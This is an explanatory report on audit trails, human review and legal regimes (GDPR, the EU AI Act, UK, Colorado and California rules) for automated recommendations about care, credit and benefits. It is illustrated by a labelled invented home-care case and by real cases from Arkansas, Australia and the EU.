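# Accountability and audit trails for automated recommendations that draw on sensitive data

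## What an audit trail is for and why recommendations from sensitive data need one

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of how an outcome came about, stored so that later changes or deletions can be detected. Hospitals, insurers, lenders, employers and public agencies increasingly need such records because they use software that draws on health, financial or other sensitive data to recommend what to do about a person: how soon a patient should see a specialist, whether to grant a loan, how many hours of home care to fund. Months or years after someone acts on a recommendation, the person affected, a court, an auditor, or the organisation itself after something has gone wrong may want to know why. How much they can find out depends largely on what the organisation recorded at the time.

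### An invented case

The following case is an invention: no such agency, formula or person exists. A public agency handles 12,000 home-care assessments a year, and its software computes the weekly hours of care for each applicant:

weekly hours = 8 + 2 × mobility need (0 to 5) + hospital stays + 3 if there is a dementia diagnosis − 4 if the file lists a relative living in the home

Ms R. now has 18 hours a week. At her new assessment the system recommends 14.

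| Input | Ms R.'s file | Hours according to the file | Hours according to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | same for everyone | 8 | 8 |
| Mobility need | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Hospital stays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dementia diagnosis | none | 0 | 0 |
| Relative in the home | yes | −4 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 18 |

The relative moved out last year, but the file still lists them. The software's arithmetic was correct, so the figure 14 doesn't look odd to someone who sees nothing else. If the agency acts on that figure, Ms R. will lose 208 hours of care over a year.

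In January 2016 Arkansas stopped leaving home-care hours to the discretion of nurses and began calculating them with an algorithm. The official reason, given in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, was that federal officials had approved the care programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Ethel Jacobs, a bed-ridden woman of 90 with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued on her behalf, reports in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that 47% of participants lost hours. The judge ruled that the notice she received did not adequately explain the cut, and the department then rewrote its notices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. The department's own officials may not have been able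 to explain the cut either. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a campaign document that gives one side's account, says that the algorithm was 16 pages long and that senior officials testified they did not understand it.

In a more recent parallel, Australia uses a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels based on home-care assessments, as the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and that the public could not tell from published information how answers led to results. Ombudsman Iain Anderson also considered many of the outcomes inappropriate, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The number of inappropriate outcomes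 is unknown, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that the results are hard to check than that they are often wrong.

### The basic terms

A recommendation is a score, ranking, classification or proposed action about a person that a system produces for someone, or another system, to act on. The decision is the act that changes the person's position. In Ms R.'s case, the 14 hours are a recommendation, and the decision would be a caseworker's approval of the cut. The system does not have to use machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers systems that follow predefined rules, as the home-care formula does.

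The same briefing warns that a recommendation can become the decision in practice. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. If a caseworker approves whatever figure appears on the screen, the formula has set Ms R.'s hours, no matter who signed the letter. Some rights under European law depend on how large a part the software played in the decision.

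Sensitive data are data whose use or exposure can seriously harm a person. They include health, biometric, ethnic and financial data, as well as facts that someone can infer from more ordinary entries. A dementia diagnosis is an obvious example. The field for a live-in relative is a less obvious one, because anyone who reads the agency's corrected entry alongside the mobility score learns that a woman who has trouble moving about probably lives alone.

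Accountability means that someone identifiable can be questioned about an outcome and can face consequences for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify what they did, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A manager who has to defend Ms R.'s cut before a tribunal that can reverse it is accountable. A good record obliges people to answer, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, does not count this as accountability if their answers can never lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction, so an agency could keep a perfect trail without being accountable to anyone.

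The term audit trail has a narrower meaning in computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards body, describes it as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct the events around a security-relevant transaction. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) widens the term to include approvals, waivers and the reasons for them, alongside the technical events. The wider sense is the useful one here. If the agency had raised the deduction for a live-in relative from three hours to four, its trail should record the change, the date and who approved it, as well as Ms R.'s own case.

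An explanation is an account of why an outcome occurred, in terms its recipient can use. "We calculated 14 hours because our file lists a relative living with you" is an explanation, and Ms R. could answer it in one telephone call. An accurate explanation may not settle whether the outcome is justified, such as whether it is fair to deduct four hours for a relative who may have a full-time job. Some systems are also harder to explain than others. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, points out that one can trace a simple model from input to output, whereas the usual methods for explaining a complex one after the fact yield only an approximation, with no guarantee of accuracy.

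### Four questions for later

Anyone who looks into a disputed outcome needs the answers to four questions.

1. What did the system know? For Ms R., this means the four inputs with their values on that day, and where each came from.
2. What did it recommend? 14 hours, under a particular version of the formula.
3. Who decided, and with what authority? A name is only half of the answer. The other half is whether that person was free to grant 18.
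4. Which data made the difference? The entry about the relative, since without it the result is 18.

Not every input the software read made the difference. It also read Ms R.'s dementia field, which added no hours. Her mobility score added eight hours, more than any other input, but has nothing to do with the mistake.

Answers written afterwards are less credible than answers recorded at the time. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes this point from administrative law, where American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and regard reasons supplied later with suspicion. A record written after a complaint may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

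### Why ordinary logs fall short

Most software keeps logs, mainly so that engineers can find faults. A typical entry records a time, a case number, a user account and a note that the operation succeeded. In Ms R.'s case, the entry might show which account saved a figure of 14 and when.

Such a log may record that the program read the field for a live-in relative, but often not what the field contained. That value is stored in the case database, which keeps only the current version of the file. Suppose Ms R. calls and a clerk corrects the entry. The database now lists no relative, the formula gives 18, and nobody can work out where 14 came from. The correction has erased the evidence of the error, which was also the best lead for finding other people whose files were out of date in the same way.

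A record can keep a result but lose the reason for it. This is usually a problem for whoever investigates later, but it can cause harm sooner if software acts on the incomplete record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, an asylum seeker in Australia. He won his appeal in one division of a tribunal, which sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs. A second division then found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with the matter. The department's staff entered this finding without the reason. Its software treated "no jurisdiction" as a sign that Mr D had never made a lawful application, and automatically cancelled his visa. His employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income for more than two months while the department, which had the tribunal's full decision all along, declined to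 check it.

A log often records a recommendation without the version of the system that produced it. Ojewale and colleagues write that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved its release, because the records are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. They illustrate this with imagined incidents at a bank and a clinic, but do not count how often it happens.

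A user account in a log is very little evidence of who made a decision. In 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments. Nobody built that step into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically, and the officials did not exercise their discretion either. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 to September 2023, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. A log with an official's name beside each cancellation would have looked much the same if the officials had considered every case carefully. In the aged-care system, human delegates decide each person's funding level but must follow prescribed rules, according to internal emails in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The Ombudsman found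 that the law gives delegates no power to replace the algorithm's result, so a log entry naming the delegate would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

Logs are weakest at showing which data determined a recommendation. Anyone who has the inputs to the home-care formula can work this out on paper, but when a system chains several models and searches together, even a log that satisfies the law may not show it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that the logging duties in the EU's AI Act serve to monitor a system as a whole, so a provider can fulfil them and still not know which retrieval or model step determined a contested decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when a frontier AI model decides, the reasons exist, if anywhere, in activation patterns that people cannot currently interpret, and that courts will need a new kind of record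 to review.

*Brain API* (2026) provides one of a few measurements of the gap between a purpose-built audit trail and an ordinary log. It presents a control layer for software agents that records every choice, and compares that record with the log of an ordinary admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time. The purpose-built record contained the answers to all six of the paper's questions about a decision, while the log contained the answers to two. The perfect score means little, because the paper tests its own system on questions that suit it. The log's score is more informative, because the comparison gave the log credit for every violation message it really produces.

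Brandes looked at records that the law already requires. Online platforms in the EU must give reasons when they restrict someone's content, and they file those reasons in a public database. Of ten questions that Brandes thinks a decision record must answer, the database's format covers four fully, two partly and four not at all. One of the missing four is whether anybody could re-derive the decision. In 18 of 25 real statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform applied. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, but these gaps appear even in records that, unlike ordinary logs, were designed to hold reasons.

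### The danger in a fuller record

If the agency keeps only "14 hours, approved", Ms R. cannot tell what to dispute. If it also keeps the four inputs and shows them to her, she will probably spot the mistake at once. If it records the source and date of each input as well, it can look for other files with the same fault.

If someone stole the records, the short entry would harm hardly anyone, but the full one would reveal how badly Ms R. moves, that she has been in hospital twice, and who used to live with her. It would therefore expose a relative who never applied for anything. After five years at 12,000 assessments a year, the agency would hold 60,000 full entries. An audit trail is also hard to reduce. It has to keep the outdated entry, which explains the 14, and it has to resist deletion, because a trail would prove little if the agency could delete entries from it unnoticed. But good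 practice with sensitive data is to hold less of it for a shorter time.

Organisations already keep a lot of records. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, respondents generally reported that their automatic records included customer information, usage logs and financial details. Keeping more records does not necessarily make them more accurate. Brandes reports that some of the 100 respondents had seen colleagues adjust the timing or content of records, file events under flattering categories, or falsify records, although most of those who noticed any change from record-keeping thought it was positive.

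Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue against recording and disclosing everything, because of the risk to privacy and because too much material can hide what matters as well as secrecy does. They propose that organisations first identify who will ask for the records, then record what that court, regulator or internal reviewer needs. This helps the agency up to a point. An auditor who wants to know how many entries about relatives are out of date can probably manage with dates and outcomes and no names, but Ms R. has to see her own entry to get her four hours back. The agency therefore cannot leave the entry out, but it can restrict who opens it, since a thief could learn from the corrected version that she lives alone.

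## Working out when a recommendation counts as a legally regulated decision

Before the home-care agency settles who may see its records, it needs to know which laws govern its software. The software's formula only recommends 14 hours, and a caseworker signs the letter. In some places, the caseworker's involvement exempts the agency from the rules on automated decisions. In others, the rules apply anyway, or the agency is exempt only if it can prove that the caseworker did more than sign.

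The table shows how five laws would treat the agency if it operated in each place.

| Law | When a recommendation triggers duties | What a human reviewer changes | The home-care agency | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody really decides except the software, or others draw strongly on its score | Real involvement takes the decision out of scope | Covered if caseworkers simply follow the figure | May 2018 |
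| EU: AI Act | An AI system serves a listed purpose, such as granting or cutting benefits | Very little | Probably outside, because people wrote the formula | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement takes the decision out of scope | Covered if caseworkers simply follow the figure | February 2026 |
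| Colorado: SB 26-189 | The output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome | Nothing, unless the deployer can show independent judgement | Exempt as a public body | 1 January 2027, with enforcement frozen |
| California: privacy regulations | The output replaces human decision-making | Sufficient involvement takes the system out of scope | Outside, because the rules cover businesses | 1 January 2027 |

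### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ms R.'s cut easily meets the condition about effects. The EU's data protection authorities gave the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect in their guidelines, revised in 2018.

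An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then the person needs safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the rights to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

The GDPR sets stricter conditions for solely automated decisions that use special categories of data. These categories are health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Financial data are not included, even though their exposure can cause harm. To use special category data in such a decision, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the people affected.

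Three of the four facts in Ms R.'s file are health data. The GDPR normally allows an agency to use such data to provide social care, but providing care is not a sufficient ground for basing a solely automated decision on it. Consent is a poor basis too, since a person who depends on the agency for care is hardly free to refuse. The agency would therefore need either a suitable statute or caseworkers who make the decision themselves.

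Another question is whether a recommendation can itself be a decision. In one case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that its scores were not decisions because it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

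The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The judges were worried that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights against the lender but not the agency, even though only the agency could explain the score.

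The Court did not define "strongly". It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers an organisation that both calculates the figure and acts on it, as the home-care agency does. This arrangement does not create the gap in legal protection that arose in SCHUFA, so the agency could argue that only the caseworker's approval is the decision. The argument would help it little, because under the 2018 guidelines a decision remains solely automated if staff routinely apply the output without any actual influence on the result. On either reading, the agency has to examine what its caseworkers do with the figure, which it cannot learn from the procedure manual.

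The ruling matters more to outside suppliers. A company that scores applicants on its own account and sells the scores to the agency could be taking regulated decisions itself, even though it never writes to the applicants. But if the company only runs the agency's formula on the agency's instructions, the agency remains responsible for the processing.

### The AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The list also includes public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI is also high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do.

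A system that only advises can be high-risk. Article 6(3) does exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
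- prepare for an assessment.

Software that translates or indexes an applicant's documents before a caseworker reads them could qualify as preparatory. Software that recommends hours is very unlikely to qualify, and would be ruled out anyway because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Under the Act's definition, which comes from the GDPR, profiling means evaluating personal aspects of someone by automated means, including their health and economic situation. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market.

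The home-care formula probably falls outside the Act at an earlier step. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Somebody at the agency chose to deduct four hours for a live-in relative. If the agency replaced the formula with a model that had learned its weights from old assessments, it would have a high-risk system. Ms R. would lose the same four hours either way, and Article 22 would apply to both versions.

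An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, whether a European deployer may automate a decision depends mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive scheme. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations judge this, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so the definition may change without a new Act.

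For ordinary data, an organisation no longer has to fit a solely automated decision into one of the three old exceptions. A lender that uses only income and repayment records can refuse loans automatically, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data, tells applicants about the decision, and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based even partly on special category data. The decision about Ms R. is covered because it uses her mobility score and hospital stays. If the caseworker's involvement is not meaningful, the agency can make the decision only if she explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

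The UK data protection regulator treated token human involvement as insufficient in its AI guidance, which predates the Act. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other information and to have the authority and competence to go against it. This is close to the European position. The Act mainly changes what an organisation may do once it admits that nobody was meaningfully involved.

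### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado regulates recommendations more directly. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its duties apply when that output materially influences a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

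To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a *de minimis*, or negligible, factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by constraining the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The second requirement makes the test narrower than the one in Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) points out that under the old law it was enough that the output could have altered the outcome.

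If a caseworker approves 14 hours for Ms R. because the screen shows 14, both parts are clearly present. If the caseworker visits her, works out her needs from scratch and would have reached the same result without the software, the second part is doubtful.

The Colorado General Assembly excluded many tools and uses, including databases, calculators, and spreadsheets that people have to analyse themselves and that contain no machine learning. It also excluded fraud prevention, cybersecurity and advertising. Tools that solely summarise, organise, translate or route information for a person to review are excluded too, but a system that adds a score or recommendation can lose that exclusion. General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

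The Act does not define "calculator", but the maker of a home-care formula seems to have a weak argument for calling it one if the software reads a personal file and recommends how much care someone should get.

#### The presumption in the adopted rules

A regulator would have trouble proving what was in a caseworker's mind, so the legislature allowed the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence. The Colorado Department of Law did so in the rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if a system ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews this output before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision.

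A system is therefore in scope if a reviewer even glances at the score, unless the deployer can rebut the presumption. Hiding the score from the decision-maker may not take the system out of scope. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may also have material influence if someone uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or to decide without meaningful human involvement.

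The rules illustrate the presumption with a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Staney reports that the relevant evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial other information and the time, authority and expertise to carry it out. Evidence that the employer has decided against the system's output also counts.

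The presumption more or less settles a disagreement among lawyers. In June, ZwillGen thought that a deployer might fall outside the Act if a person reviewed every output along with the underlying data and exercised independent judgement. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), published the day before the rules were adopted, stressed that Colorado has no general exception for human review, and that a company would have little reason to use a tool whose output was negligible. Under the adopted rules, a deployer can fall outside the Act in the way ZwillGen described, but it has to prove that it qualifies.

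Business groups had wanted something narrower. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urged the department to bring the presumption in its October draft back to the statutory standard. This objection has some merit, because the Act requires an effect on the outcome, and a person can see a score without being swayed by it. But the Act expressly permits presumptions, and an employer is much better placed than the state to show what its managers looked at. The department published different drafts in August and October, and many law firms' summaries describe one of those, so deployers should check the date of any guide they use.

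#### Who is exempt in Colorado

The home-care agency is probably exempt, even though public benefits are on the Act's list. The Act defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law, in a letter accompanying the October draft, said the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The department only encourages them to comply when they provide essential services.

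If the agency hired a private company to make the decisions, that company could be a deployer, and a cut from 18 hours to 14 would probably be an "adverse outcome", which includes a material reduction in a service. But the company might qualify for another exemption. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to contractors when they provide services to those organisations. These are typically health providers and insurers, but can include public programmes that pay for care. The exemption does not cover decisions about their own employees and job applicants. Patients must still receive a general notice that the organisation uses such technology, and more detailed information if the technology is used to decide whether they qualify for financial assistance.

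Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and outside consumer data count as compliant in their insurance business, but not as employers. Lenders remain covered, but they can use the notices they already send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act if those notices also contain what Colorado requires. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the adopted rules also treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

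None of these exemptions releases an organisation from its other duties. Federal credit laws require lenders to send notices to applicants they refuse, regardless of whether a person or a program made the decision. HIPAA governs how an organisation uses and discloses health records, however it makes its decisions. The Arkansas judge found Ethel Jacobs's notice inadequate without needing a law on automated decisions.

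#### The freeze on enforcement

The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, but the state may be unable to enforce it for some time. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved a delay that both xAI and the state had requested, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). xAI promised to seek an injunction within 28 days after the state adopted final rules for the 2024 law or a replacement.

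The attorney general cannot enforce the new Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If the 28 days run from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file. The law firm notes that xAI may not file, and it is unclear what would then happen to the freeze. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general, and become final 20 days after publication.

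The freeze may prevent some penalties permanently, not just delay them. Luitel (2026), in *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules*, describes it as protecting any violation that occurs up to the fourteenth day after the ruling. On that reading, an employer that ignored the Act in January could never face state enforcement for that month's violations. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw criticises this promise as non-binding and undefined.

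Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Once enforcement begins, the attorney general must offer 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. This requirement ends in 2030. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, and ZwillGen notes that each person affected counts as a separate violation.

### California's way out

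California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's and treat human involvement in almost the opposite way. They are regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, and they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The reviewer must meet three conditions for involvement to count:

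1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse it along with any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A company whose reviewers meet all three conditions is outside these rules. Many smaller companies are also outside them, because the privacy law covers only businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such thresholds and includes non-profit organisations. California's list of significant decisions covers finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but leaves out insurance and public benefits.

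California's rules therefore don't cover the home-care agency, both because it is a public body and because of what it decides. They might cover a large private care company that used the same formula to allot its services. Even then, the company would owe Ms R. nothing under these rules if the caseworker knows what the formula leaves out, checks the file against other evidence and can grant 18 hours. In Colorado, the company would have to prove that the caseworker worked this way before it could benefit, and it would have to keep the proof.

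### What a nominal reviewer is worth

Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note on the California regulations, observes that they encourage companies to keep a human critically "in the loop". That is a sensible aim, and some companies will respond by giving their staff real authority. But companies also have a strong incentive to stay out of scope. A company that is in scope has to tell people about the technology in advance, explain on request how it reached a result, and offer either a way to opt out or a human appeal. A company can avoid these duties by having a human reviewer, and cursory review costs much less than careful review.

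Suppose a care company handled 12,000 assessments a year, as many as the invented agency. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 2,000 hours, while 30 seconds each would take 100. Either way, an employee's name would be on every decision. The 30-second review would fail California's second condition, but enforcing that condition depends on someone discovering that the required analysis never took place. The person affected is unlikely to find out, since a company that considers itself out of scope won't send the notice that might have prompted questions.

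In their 2018 guidelines, European authorities warned organisations that they cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and courts have been willing to check whether that involvement was real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated decisions because human involvement was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to go to court to establish this, and few people who lose a loan or some hours of care will do the same.

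Colorado's presumption removes much of the benefit of adding a reviewer's signature, because a signature alone does not rebut it. But since past departures from the system's output count as evidence of independence, companies have a smaller temptation to arrange a few harmless ones and keep them on file. That would still be harder than adding a signature, because the company would also have to show what its reviewers examined and how much time they had.

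If the law accepted a caseworker's signature as proof that a person had made the decision, Ms R. would be worse off with a caseworker who never opens her file than with no caseworker. Without one, she could demand that a person look at her case, and that person might ask whether her relative still lives there.

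## Setting what the system may do and which data it may use

However the law treats a caseworker's signature, the home-care agency has to decide what its software may do before anyone signs. It needs an authority boundary, which is a written and technically enforced limit on what a system may do, and with which data, without a person's approval. A written limit is of little use without technical enforcement, as the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments in Australia showed.

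### Listing every action

Suppose the home-care software, which appears only to calculate hours, also sorts cases into a queue, requests missing documents from applicants, and holds each file until the documents arrive. Any of these steps can harm someone. While a file is on hold, the applicant gets no extra care, even though nobody has refused it.

Whoever draws up the list should start from the software's technical permissions rather than its manual, because the permissions show every record it can change, every message it can send and every other program it can call. The list should also cover what happens if nobody acts. For example, if a proposed cut takes effect unless a caseworker objects within ten days, the software makes cuts on its own whenever caseworkers fall behind.

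### Rating the actions and assigning levels

The agency then rates each action on four points: how badly an error would hurt the person, how completely someone could undo it, how many people one fault could affect, and how sensitive the data are that the action uses or reveals.

A reversible decision can still do lasting harm. A clerk can restore Ms R.'s 18 hours in a minute, but if the agency takes ten weeks to notice its mistake, she has lost 40 hours of help that nobody can give back. The number of people affected depends on the rule, not the single case. A caseworker who misreads a file harms one applicant, while a mistake in the deduction for relatives would affect everyone with a relative on file.

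The worst of the four ratings should determine the level. If the agency averaged them, the harm from each cut would count for less because it affects only one person. Utah applies a similar principle when it chooses which medical uses of AI to allow on trial. According to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo.

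Four levels are enough for most organisations:

- Act alone: the system acts and records that it did so.
- Act and notify: the system acts, then tells the person affected and a named member of staff, who can reverse the action.
- Propose only: nothing changes until an authorised person decides.
- Forbidden: the system may not even make a proposal.

High-impact actions are those that are hard to reverse or have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They should normally start at "propose only", which requires a person who is free to choose a different result. Australia's aged-care delegates would not meet this requirement because they have no power to replace the algorithm's result.

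The last level exists because some proposals do damage even if a person rejects them. If the software suggests that an applicant is lying about who lives with them, the suspicion may stay in the file and influence the next assessment.

Each level also needs an owner who is neither the developer nor a manager whose budget benefits from changing the level. The owner should decide what evidence would justify raising the level before anyone collects it. Lowering a level should be much easier. A supervisor who notices something wrong should be able to return an action to "propose only" at once and justify it afterwards.

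### The home-care agency's table

| Action | What an error would do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Book an assessment visit | Waste a journey | Act alone |
| Ask an applicant to confirm an old entry | Cause a needless letter | Act alone |
| Move an urgent case forward | Make others wait slightly longer | Act and notify |
| Put a case on hold or move it back | Delay care | Propose only |
| Keep or raise someone's current hours | Waste money, or miss a growing need | Act and notify, if the law allows it |
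| Set a new applicant's first award | Give too few hours, with no earlier figure to compare | Propose only |
| Reduce hours by any amount | Take away care that nobody can give back | Propose only |
| End someone's care | Take away all care | Forbidden |
| Estimate who may be hiding something | Leave a suspicion on file | Forbidden |
| Change a file, the formula or this table | Remove the limits themselves | Forbidden |

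The director of home care owns the table and can raise a level only in writing. Any supervisor can lower one.

Ms R.'s 14 hours fall under "reduce hours", so she keeps her 18 until a caseworker decides otherwise. The lowest result the formula can produce is 8 − 4 = 4 hours, so the software has no basis for proposing to end anyone's care and is not allowed to do so.

The condition on keeping or raising hours comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies even if the person welcomes the decision. Without a suitable statute, an agency in the EU would have to change that row to "propose only".

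### Power to approve but not to refuse

Under the table's rules, the software may confirm or add hours for people who already receive care, but it may not take any away. This is because granting too many hours loses the agency some money, while granting too few leaves somebody without the help they need, and that person may be the least able to object.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) applies this idea to health insurance. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Similarly, an insurer's ordinary employees may approve a request, but only a licensed professional may refuse or change it.

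Automatic approval is probably lawful under the Act. One sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for licensed professionals, and read alone it would seem to cover approvals, but it refers back to the provision on refusals and changes.

The word "modify" closes a gap in one-sided authority. Suppose Ms R. were a new applicant with the same outdated entry. If the software granted her 14 hours, the letter would look like an approval, even though she was due four more. An approval can be judged harmless only by comparing it with something, such as a doctor's request or the hours the person already has. New applicants to the agency have neither, so the table does not let the software set a first award.

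Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version of the bill would have barred the use of AI to deny claims, but the enacted law does not mention AI.

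An advantage of the Arizona law is that a director who signs whatever is suggested breaks it whether the suggestion came from a junior colleague or a program. But the law covers only denials, not delays or partial approvals, so an insurer could let software repeatedly ask for more documents without the director ever seeing the case. In California, that would risk breaking the ban on delay.

#### Medicare's WISeR pilot

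The US federal government is testing one-sided authority, where a system may approve a request but not refuse it, in Medicare, its health insurance mainly for people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and similar technology to check whether Medicare should cover certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but any recommendation against coverage must come from a licensed clinician, "not a machine".

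According to a CMS fact sheet, these clinicians, who have the power to refuse, work for the companies themselves, which earn money from refusals. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal by taking the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score.

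CMS tries to offset this incentive. It audits the companies' findings and reduces their pay for inaccurate ones. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and a company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. If an appeal overturns the refusal, the company gets no payment or has to return it.

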